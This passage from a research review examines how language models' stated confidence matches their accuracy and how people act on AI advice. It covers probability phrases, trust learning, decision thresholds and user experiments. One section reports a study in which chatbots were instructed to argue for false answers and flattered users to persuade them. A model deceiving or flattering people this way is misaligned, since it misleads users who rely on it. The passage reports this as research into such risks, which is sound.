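| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

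Matched wording closed more than half of the AUROC gap for GPT-3.5 and about a third for PaLM 2. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the average AUROC was 0.65 and the average ECE was 0.20, both still better than with ordinary wording.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity. When the prompt asked it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by naming another option. This reason was false, so the doubt was useful only as a signal.

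### Why better judgment did not bring better answers

In the multiple-choice part, participants also had to choose an answer after reading the model's. Those using GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. With PaLM 2, participants were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped participants estimate its accuracy but didn't make their own answers more accurate.

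Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which other answer is right. Suppose the model puts 40% on option C. The remaining 60% is spread over three other options, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject has to treat them alike, at 20% each, so C is still the best choice. This holds at any level of confidence, because the model has already picked the option it rates highest. A warning can improve the reader's answer only if the reader has some other source of knowledge, and most participants had none. They followed the model in 82% of cases. When they switched, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

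Unlike the participants, the man with the cold can call a pharmacist, so a doubtful "yes" is useful to him even if he knows nothing about decongestants.

### What people hear in "likely"

Many replies contain no percentage, only a phrase that the reader has to turn into a probability. People agree fairly well on average about what these phrases mean. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median readings that Fagen-Ulmschneider collected: 95% for "almost certain", 90% for "highly likely", 70% for "likely" and "probably", and 20% for "unlikely". Individual readings vary, with a spread of about 11 points around "likely" and 15 around "unlikely".

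Some words vary much more in meaning. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common. One patient could therefore take "a reaction is possible" to mean a remote risk, and another could take it to mean a serious one.

Phrases are also too coarse for decisions that require high confidence. The man wants to be 99% sure before he skips the call, which means he accepts a one in a hundred chance of error. The typical reader takes "almost certain" to mean about 95%, a one in twenty chance of error, and there is hardly any phrase between that and "certain".

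#### Do models mean the same thing?

Models and people assign similar numbers to probability phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on eleven phrases, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people, but their numbers were mostly a little higher. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

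Models were more consistent than people in one respect. The probabilities assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100%. People's added up to 85%, and the models' to about 96%.

Knowing what a phrase means is different from using it at the right moment, however. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions using such phrases and then worked out, from which answers were right, how much confidence each phrase deserved. These are some of the scores for GPT-4o on science questions, next to people's average readings:

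| Phrase | People's reading | GPT-4o's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The scores make more sense as a ranking than as accuracies, because they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1 and GPT-4o can hardly have been wrong every time it wrote "likely". "I think" ranked slightly above "almost certain" and far above "very likely", the reverse of how a reader would take them. On a set of school maths problems, people's readings of GPT-4o's phrases separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. That was the worst of the eight combinations of model and question set. In the other seven, people's readings did clearly better than chance.

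A chatbot also has to pass on other people's uncertainty, for example when it summarises a leaflet. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, using sentences about what a named person believes, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants and models estimated the probability the speaker had in mind. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of ten models gave answers close to those of 94 people. With checkable facts, the models' answers depended on whether the statement was true, much more than people's did.

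The same thing happened when ChatGPT wrote headlines in June 2024. Belem and colleagues gave it two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The second headline is arguably more responsible, but neither includes the scientists' stated confidence.

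### Learning to correct a number

People who can't judge a single answer might still learn from many answers how much to trust a chatbot's stated confidence. If answers it gives with "90%" confidence keep turning out wrong, they could start to treat "90%" as 70%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people do this.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence figure. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The 50 rounds took about nine minutes. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help, and anyone who did better than chance had learned what the confidence figures meant.

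The AI was right half the time in every version, but the confidence it displayed differed. In the overconfident version, it showed around 88% confidence when it was right and around 50% when it was wrong, so the best rule was to believe it only above 75%. The best cut-off was 50% in the standard version and 25% in the underconfident version. In a fourth version, the confidence figures were reversed, so a low figure meant the AI was probably right.

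| Version | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people who saw the overconfident version accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%.

#### The correction as a formula

Li and Steyvers describe what a participant learns with two numbers. If the AI displays confidence $c$, the participant privately takes the chance that it is right to be $v$, where

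$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number $b$ measures a participant's general trust in the AI. When the displayed confidence is 50%, the last term is zero, so how much the participant believes the AI depends only on $b$. The number $w$ measures how strongly the participant responds to changes in the displayed confidence. A participant with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the displayed confidence at face value. Temperature scaling, the developer's correction, is the special case in which $b=0$ and $w=1/T$.

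In the overconfident version, participants' average $b$ fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, and their average $w$ rose from about 0.55 to about 2.8. Putting those averages into the formula shows how their reading of the figures changed. The last column follows from the way Li and Steyvers generated the figures.

| Displayed confidence | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 rounds | Share actually right |
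| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | 32% | about 1% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% | about 26% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | about 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% | nearly 100% |

People learned which figures to distrust, but were still too trusting of 60% and 70%.

The two numbers change a little after every round. The participant compares $v$ with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts by a fraction of the difference:

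$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha\,(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\beta\,(g-v)\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Suppose the AI displays 60%, the participant reads this as 70%, and the AI turns out to be wrong. The difference is −0.70. In the overconfident version the average $\alpha$ after an error was 0.46, so $b$ falls by 0.32, while $w$ hardly changes. The participant will read the next "60%" as 63%. After a right answer the average $\alpha$ was only 0.29, so trust in the AI fell more after an error than it rose after a right answer. This rule reproduced 75% of the participants' judgments.

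In the reversed version, 44% of participants still got less than about 60% right in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other versions. By the end, these participants' $w$ was close to 0, which means they had stopped using the figure. The people who succeeded had a $w$ of about −2. They had also started by assuming that a higher figure meant the AI was more likely to be right, but they changed that assumption much faster when the AI was wrong.

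#### Why a chatbot is harder to learn

The task was much easier than learning about a real chatbot, because the displayed figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia. A user's mental correction, like a developer's fitted map, can fix the level of the figures but not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

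The participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a user would need about 250 answers to see that many errors, and would have to find out whether each answer was right. So people can learn to discount an overconfident advisor within minutes when errors are common and feedback is immediate, but learning to do so with a real chatbot would take far longer.

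### What happens without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on what people learn about an advisor from conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers.

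The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and to say false things if necessary. For the first four questions, it argued either only for right answers ("helpful") or only for wrong ones ("unhelpful"). In the fifth conversation, which tested how much people now relied on it, the chatbot always disagreed with them. Only some participants were told the right answer after each conversation.

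This is how often people adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Feedback? | After a helpful chatbot | After an unhelpful chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

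The last two rows come from an experiment with 420 students. Without feedback, the unhelpful chatbot, which had a terrible record, seems to have been more persuasive than the helpful one, which had a perfect record (48% versus 38%). But the difference could be chance, so the experiment showed no detectable effect of a chatbot's record on its persuasiveness.

When the chatbot argued for a wrong answer for the first time, 67% of the people who had learned to trust it gave up a right answer they had been about 95% sure of. This wasn't unreasonable, because the feedback on the four earlier questions had shown them that the chatbot was right every time and that they had been confidently wrong on two. Feedback teaches people how often an advisor is right on average, so those who have learned that the average is high are more likely to follow the advisor when it is wrong.

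#### Trust starts high

People mostly seem to start out trusting a chatbot and then lose trust if someone shows them its errors. Jones and colleagues had expected something closer to the opposite, that people would be wary at first and rely on the chatbot more as it proved reliable. In their fourth experiment, participants talked either to GPT-5 or to another person with the same instructions. When the two sides disagreed in a first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisors 50%. After that, a good record raised GPT-5's success only slightly, to 90%, while a mixed record lowered it to 55%.

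The participants noticed some signs of error on their own. In the experiment with 420 students, those without feedback went along with the chatbot on 81% of the first four questions when it argued for the truth, and on 48% when it argued for a falsehood. They often resisted a particular false claim but didn't conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. In an earlier experiment, people without feedback followed the helpful and unhelpful chatbots equally, although they reported afterwards that the unhelpful one had said wrong things more often.

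The resistance also depended on what people already knew. Across the experiments, someone who was 50% confident in their own answer was almost as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one, with a difference of about 1 percentage point. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, which is when they are least able to tell a true answer from a false one.

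#### What made the chatbot persuasive

Conversation made students much more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 42% adopted it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that gave its answer without reasons. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, because flattery wasn't assigned at random. GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did but was still very persuasive.

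Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't make people harder to mislead. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were slightly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their questionnaire score.

These numbers probably overstate how badly people do with an ordinary chatbot. The participants, mostly students, had nothing to gain from a right answer, and the chatbot was set up to mislead them, whereas most wrong advice is a mistake. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more reliable because the 420 students were randomly assigned to one or the other.

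### How often does real advice bring feedback?

Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbot users find out whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues argue that they rarely do. People ask about things they don't know, so they can't check the answer against their own knowledge. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and they depend on much else besides the advice. Some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel, never get a definite answer.

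The closest evidence on how often users check answers is a small survey by Yun and Bickmore, in which about a fifth of chatbot users cross-checked what they read. Suppose, generously, that a user learns the truth about one answer in five and that the chatbot is right nine times in ten. The user would then discover about one error in every 50 answers, compared with about 25 for participants in the dots experiment.

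The feedback that does arrive is also lopsided. If the chatbot wrongly tells the man that his decongestant is unsafe, he won't take it and will never learn that the answer was wrong. If it wrongly tells him that the tablet is safe, he may take it, come to no harm because a risky combination doesn't harm everyone every time, and count the wrong answer as right.

Using an AI's advice may be enough to raise people's trust in it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them a ready-made plan from GPT-4. People asked for the plan 81% of the time. Their confidence in the AI rose after they used it, although nobody had told them whether the plan was any good. In a second study with 300 people, the researchers chose at random who would see the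 advice. Seeing it raised participants' confidence in both the AI and their own planning.

Colombatto and colleagues had removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. In the first study, 15% of the plans written with the AI's advice included that step, compared with 30% of those written without the advice. Participants chose whether to take the advice, so those who declined it may have been better planners. But their plans were otherwise much less complete, covering 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for plans written with advice. Participants' confidence in the AI did not predict whether they noticed the missing step.

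Users can get some feedback by asking questions they already know the answers to. The man could ask the chatbot about the blood pressure medicine he has taken for years and compare the reply with the leaflet in the box. But a question about a common medicine with a public leaflet is probably easy, so a good answer would be only weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable on rarer combinations of drugs.

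## When does miscalibration cause an error to be acted on?

Overconfidence leads someone to act on a wrong answer only if it raises the stated confidence above that person's threshold for acting. The same chatbot can therefore harm one user greatly and another not at all. Advisors A and B, which both get 70 of 100 answers right, show how the harm depends on the stakes.

### The threshold

Suppose that acting on right advice leaves a person better off by $G$ than ignoring it, and acting on wrong advice leaves them worse off by $L$. If the advice has probability $p$ of being right, acting is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average and ignoring it is worth 0. So the person should act when

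$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Both quantities are differences between outcomes. For the man with the cold, $G$ is the difference between taking a safe tablet and not taking it, and $L$ is the difference between taking a dangerous tablet and not taking it. *The threshold model revisited* uses the same four outcomes for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

The threshold for acting need not be 50%. In an example from *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), a couple planning an outdoor wedding may well move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain. If 30% is exactly their threshold, they think a soaked wedding is a little over twice as bad as a needless move. Doctors often work backwards from a threshold in the same way. Van Calster and Vickers explain in *Calibration of risk prediction models* that the odds at the threshold equal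 the harm of acting needlessly divided by the benefit of acting when needed. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 20% therefore accepts up to four needless biopsies for each cancer found.

### What B's errors cost

As before, B states 95% on 60 answers and 60% on the other 40, and A always states 70%. Let $G$ be 1. A trusting user takes B's figures at face value, while an informed user knows that B's answers are correct 90% of the time when it states 95% and 40% of the time when it states 60%.

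| Loss $L$ | Threshold | A | B, trusting user | B, informed user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 30 errors, net 40 | 30 errors, net 40 | 6 errors, net 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 errors, net 0 | 6 errors, net 36 | 6 errors, net 36 |
| 12 | 92% | 0 errors, net 0 | 6 errors, net −18 | 0 errors, net 0 |

The errors in the table are wrong answers that the user acts on. When $L$ is 1, both of B's figures are above the threshold, so the trusting user acts on everything. The informed user skips the 40 doubtful answers, giving up 16 right ones to avoid 24 wrong ones. When $L$ is 3, the two users make identical choices. Both still act on six errors, because acting on answers with a 90% chance of being right is worthwhile on average even though some are wrong. When $L$ is 12, the threshold falls between 90% and 95%, and the trusting user loses 18 by acting where the informed user would not.

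B's miscalibration matters only to people whose threshold is between 40% and 60% or between 90% and 95%. For them, each affected answer costs

$$(G+L)\,\lvert t-a\rvert$$

on average, where $t$ is the threshold and $a$ is the accuracy of answers with that stated confidence. The stakes multiply the error, so a small gap near the top of the scale can do more damage than a large one in the middle. B's 20-point error on its doubtful answers never costs more than 20 in total, but its 5-point error on the confident ones can cost almost 60, to someone for whom $L$ is just under 19.

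Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the same formula but replace the model's accuracy with its stated confidence. The formula then measures how much a model loses, by its own estimate, when it answers a question that it should decline given its stated confidence.

Perfect calibration doesn't stop users from acting on errors either. When $L$ is 1, A's 70% is above the threshold on every answer, so its user acts on all 30 errors. When $L$ is 3 or 12, the user ignores A and loses the benefit of 70 right answers. When $L$ is 12, ignoring A is still better than trusting B.

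Underconfidence causes a less visible loss, because users who ignore good advice have no error to complain about. Suppose an advisor gets 90 of 100 answers right but states 60% confidence on each. A user with a threshold of 75% ignores them all and gets 0, when following them all would have earned 90 − 30 = 60. The loss from ignoring good advice is at most $G$ per answer, whereas acting on bad advice loses $L$, which may be enormous.

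Van Calster and Vickers studied the same problem in models that estimate patients' risk, using simulations with 500,000 cases each. Miscalibration always reduced the benefit of using the model, though less when the model discriminated well. Sometimes it made the model worse than treating every patient alike, when the model overstated risk and the threshold was above the overall frequency of the event, or when it understated risk and the threshold was below that frequency. If the "event" is an answer being right, an overconfident advisor is most dangerous to people whose threshold is above its accuracy, because they would have ignored it without its stated confidence.

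They also describe a real model, built on 150 Norwegian patients with testicular cancer, that predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy were benign, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. On 315 patients in Indiana, the model was worse than treating everyone alike at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%, but recalibration removed the harm.

### When checking first pays

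The man can also call the pharmacist. Suppose the call costs him $c$ and the pharmacist is always right. He then takes the tablet only if it is safe, so calling is worth $pG-c$. That beats acting at once if $(1-p)L>c$, and beats ignoring the advice if $pG>c$. He should therefore call when

$$\frac{c}{G}<p<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a rule of this kind for medical tests. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above a higher one, and test only if it falls in between.

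The upper limit does not depend on the gain $G$. If the man wants 99% before he skips a five-minute call, then a wrong "yes" is as bad for him as 100 such calls, or a little over eight hours on the phone. $L$ is an average that includes the many wrong answers that would do him no harm. But if even one wrong answer in twenty led to a week in hospital, 99% would probably be too low.

Here is the same comparison when a check costs 0.2:

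| Loss $L$ | Check between | A | B, trusting user | B, informed user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% and 80% | 0 errors, net 50 | 6 errors, net 56 | 6 errors, net 56 |
| 3 | 20% and 93% | 0 errors, net 50 | 6 errors, net 44 | 0 errors, net 50 |
| 12 | 20% and 98% | 0 errors, net 50 | 0 errors, net 50 | 0 errors, net 50 |

When $L$ is 12, the trusting user's result rises from −18 to 50 even though B's figures are still uncorrected, because 95% confidence is no longer enough to skip the check. When $L$ is 3, miscalibration that was previously harmless leaves the trusting user 6 worse off, because they save 12 by skipping 60 checks but lose 18 on the errors those checks would have caught.

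Discrimination determines how many checks a user needs. A's user has to check all 100 answers at each of these stakes, while B's user checks only 40 when $L$ is 1. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove a general version for deciding when an automatic check on a model's reasoning can replace an expensive one, such as inspection by a person. If the automatic score is calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds, and its average cost in the notation used here is

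$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\,c,\;(1-p)L,\;pG\,\}\big]$$

This is small when $p$ is usually near 0 or 1, a property they call sharpness.

Checks are often imperfect. Suppose the man pastes the answer into a second chatbot, which approves 95% of right answers but also half of the wrong ones. Asking takes almost no effort. Because $L$ is 12, he needs odds of 12 to 1 to act without a check. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to split that threshold in two using the test's likelihood ratios, the factors by which each result multiplies the odds. An approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the second opinion becomes useful at odds of 12/1.9, or about 86%. A rejection multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the second opinion stops being useful at odds of 120 to 1, or about 99%. Below 86%, even an approval shouldn't persuade him to take the tablet.

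### Taking a figure at face value

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that if an advisor is perfectly calibrated, a user who treats its confidence figures as true does at least as well as they would with any other rule for choosing actions from those figures, whatever the stakes. Conversely, if this is true for every possible decision, the advisor must be perfectly calibrated.

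Someone who sees only the confidence figure has to treat all the answers marked 80% alike, and the best way to treat them depends on how many are right. If 80% are right, anyone who believes the figure will choose the best treatment. The guarantee covers only rules based on the figure, which is why A satisfies it despite being a poor advisor.

For advisors that aren't perfectly calibrated, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that any user could gain from having the figures corrected, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) can be a bad guide to this loss. In one of their examples, a forecaster says 40% when the truth is 20%, and 60% when the truth is 80%. Its ECE is 0.2, but someone with a threshold of 50% loses nothing, because neither correction crosses the threshold.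 In general,

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

B's ECE of 0.11 therefore puts its CDL somewhere between 0.012 and 0.22. CDL fixes payoffs between 0 and 1, so it counts a wet coat and a week in hospital as the same size of loss. On this scale, B's loss per answer is 0.04 when $L$ is 1 and 0.014 when $L$ is 12, though the user with $L = 12$ loses more in absolute terms.

The CDL is also impossible to estimate reliably from data, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If a forecaster gives a slightly different figure each time, every figure occurs only once, and a tester who knows the outcomes can "correct" each one to 0% or 100%. They describe a perfectly calibrated forecaster that appears to lose at least 1/9 per forecast, however many forecasts the tester collects. They suggest that users round the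 figures before acting on them, and propose a measure that bounds the loss of users who round suitably. The problem is milder for chatbots, which mostly state a few round numbers.

Weaker guarantees justify less trust. Suppose a user knows only that an advisor's average confidence equals its accuracy, 70%, and that it says 90% on half its answers and 50% on the other half. If the answers marked 50% are always right, those marked 90% could be right only 40% of the time. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cautious person in such cases should assume the least favourable accuracies the guarantee allows and respond as well as possible to those. With $L$ at 3, the user in this example should ignore the advisor completely.

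But full calibration isn't always necessary. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced *decision calibration*, which requires only that people with stated losses can correctly predict how well their decisions will turn out. B fails this test even when $L$ is 3 and its user makes the right choices, because the user expects to net 48 and gets 36. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues prove that under decision calibration, the best cautious policy is again to act as if the stated figures were correct. A pharmacy with one kind of question and a known threshold could therefore require much less than perfect calibration.

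### A decision-based score for language models

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turned the threshold rule into a score for models, the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each of whom acts whenever the stated confidence $s$ reaches their own threshold $t$. The payoffs are the ones that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The average over all the users is

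$$\text{right: } s\qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s)$$

This is a proper scoring rule, and higher scores are better. A scores 0.34, B 0.41, and B with corrected figures 0.44. A wrong answer at 99% scores −3.6, which cancels more than three right answers at the same confidence. Stating 99% when the true chance is 90% lowers the average score by 0.14, compared with 0.008 under the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues. Tan and colleagues tried the same formula as a training reward and place it at the most cautious end of their range.

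Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models have since overtaken all twelve. Every model scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on medical exam questions. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, they all scored below zero, from −0.48 to −3.86, so these imaginary users would have done better to ignore every answer.

The score also differed between models that were similar on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model were both right about 20% of the time, had ECEs of 0.68 and 0.69, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

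Correcting Llama's stated confidence with isotonic regression raised its score to 0.02. A model that stated 19%, its overall accuracy, on every question would have scored the same. So the correction prevented harm mainly by lowering the stated confidence so far that almost no one would act on the answers, and it did little to help users find the right ones. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each also helped, and needed no record of past answers, but its score was still −0.25.

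Spreading thresholds evenly is convenient but unrealistic for people asking about drugs. Half of the imaginary users would act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right, and only 1% require as much confidence as the man with the cold. Wu and colleagues allow other weights for dangerous uses, which could make high thresholds count for most of the score.

### What the theory assumes

To apply the rule, the man needs to know the stakes, but he can't easily put a number on a hospital stay and doesn't know how often this combination of drugs leads to one. A rough idea may be enough, since anyone with $L$ between 3 and 8 makes the right choices with B even if they take its stated confidence at face value. A chatbot usually knows even less about how bad a mistake would be for the person asking. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) trains models to apply the threshold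 when the question gives the stakes, and to say what is missing when it doesn't.

The stakes also have to be the same for every answer at a given confidence. If 5% of a chatbot's "95%" answers are wrong, and those errors are mostly about dangerous combinations, a user who assumes they are only as harmful as average errors will act too readily, even though the chatbot is perfectly calibrated.

Finally, the theory assumes a user who does the sum and follows it. Nizri and colleagues doubt this because people seem to perceive probabilities in a distorted way. They use a standard curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks:

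$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, a value that earlier research fitted to Americans, a stated 99% feels like 95%, 95% feels like 86% and 1% feels like nearly 4%. Someone with this distortion would not act on B's "95%" when $L$ is 12, and so would avoid the loss of 18. But if an advisor were right 99% of the time when it said 99%, the same person would call the pharmacist more often than necessary.

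## What do people do when wrong advice sounds sure?

People follow wrong advice more often when it comes with higher confidence. In one experiment, they followed 28% of an AI's wrong suggestions when its displayed confidence matched its accuracy, and 41% when the displayed confidence was 10 points too high. Wrong advice can also influence people without a confidence figure. In other experiments, people who could consult a chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the chatbot gave no figure and was nearly always wrong.

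### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task people get right about 65% of the time without help. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, and only its average confidence differed between them.

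| Average confidence displayed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy gained from advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 41% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost around two fifths of the benefit of its advice. They followed wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected right advice when it was underconfident.

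Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. They had done ten practice rounds with the AI, but without learning which answers were right.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the ten practice rounds. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, 32% of the time instead of 41%, but they also rejected more of its right advice. Using the overconfident AI improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, not detectably more than the earlier 7.2.

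Ideally, participants would have subtracted 10 points from each confidence figure and kept treating the AI as right 70% of the time. Instead, they lost trust in the answers as well as the figures. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A warning that a chatbot "may be overconfident", with no indication of how much, leaves users to guess how far to adjust.

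### Labels that pointed the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion with the system's confidence labelled as high, medium or low instead of as a percentage, and could revise their answer. The suggestions came from a script and were right on ten of the 20 puzzles, much better than the 26% that people got right alone in a pilot.

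On eight puzzles the label was helpful, meaning it showed high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one. Accuracy on these rose by 20 points after the advice. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had a medium label.

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels calibrated and the misleading ones miscalibrated, but a single answer can't be either. Their experiment is closer to a test of discrimination. The high and low labels were almost worthless overall, because they helped on eight puzzles and misled on seven. The participants clearly used the labels, though anyone who knew how unreliable they were would have ignored them.

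A good part of the loss probably came from people rejecting right suggestions. Among participants who started with a wrong answer and got a right suggestion, the paper's ratio of rejections to acceptances was 0.54 when the label was helpful and 6.29 when it was misleading, so people mostly refused right advice that came with low confidence. Among those who started with a right answer and got wrong advice, the ratio of giving up that answer to keeping it rose from 0.14 to 0.46 with misleading labels, so people still kept their right answers more often than not.

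Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may also have been harder. The size of the difference between 20 points and 2 is therefore uncertain, though its direction matches the city photo results.

Participants also rated each suggestion's usefulness from 1 to 4. Suggestions with high confidence averaged 2.48 and those with low confidence 1.87. Suggestions with helpful confidence labels averaged 2.21 and those with misleading labels 2.09. Sounding sure therefore raised ratings much more than having the right level of confidence did. This fits the conjecture that training on people's ratings makes chatbots overconfident.

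### When calibration made no visible difference

Earlier research had mixed results on whether displaying a model's confidence helps people. Nizri and colleagues report that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that it helped people trust a model when they should, but did not by itself improve their decisions. Better decisions also depended on whether the person knew something that could make up for the model's errors.

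Nizri and colleagues then tested calibration directly. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain on 20 days and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, with a bonus or penalty of up to 10 cents per loan. The forecasts came from small neural networks, not language models. Recalibrating them with isotonic regression cut expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet this hardly changed participants' trust in the forecasts or the correlation between the forecasts and their decisions.

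This is weaker evidence against calibration than it looks. The uncorrected forecasts were already fairly good, whereas chatbots can be off by 40 points or more on hard questions. The correlation is also a poor test, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two forecasts. Someone who is more willing to cancel as the chance of rain rises will show much the same correlation before and after the correction. Calibration should change whether people cancel at the right probability, which a correlation doesn't measure.

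Nizri and colleagues did change behaviour with a different adjustment. They started from a psychological curve on which a stated 91% feels like about 80%, and inverted it, so that a forecast of 80% was displayed as roughly 90%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely with these deliberately miscalibrated figures than with plain calibrated ones.

### The case for exaggerating

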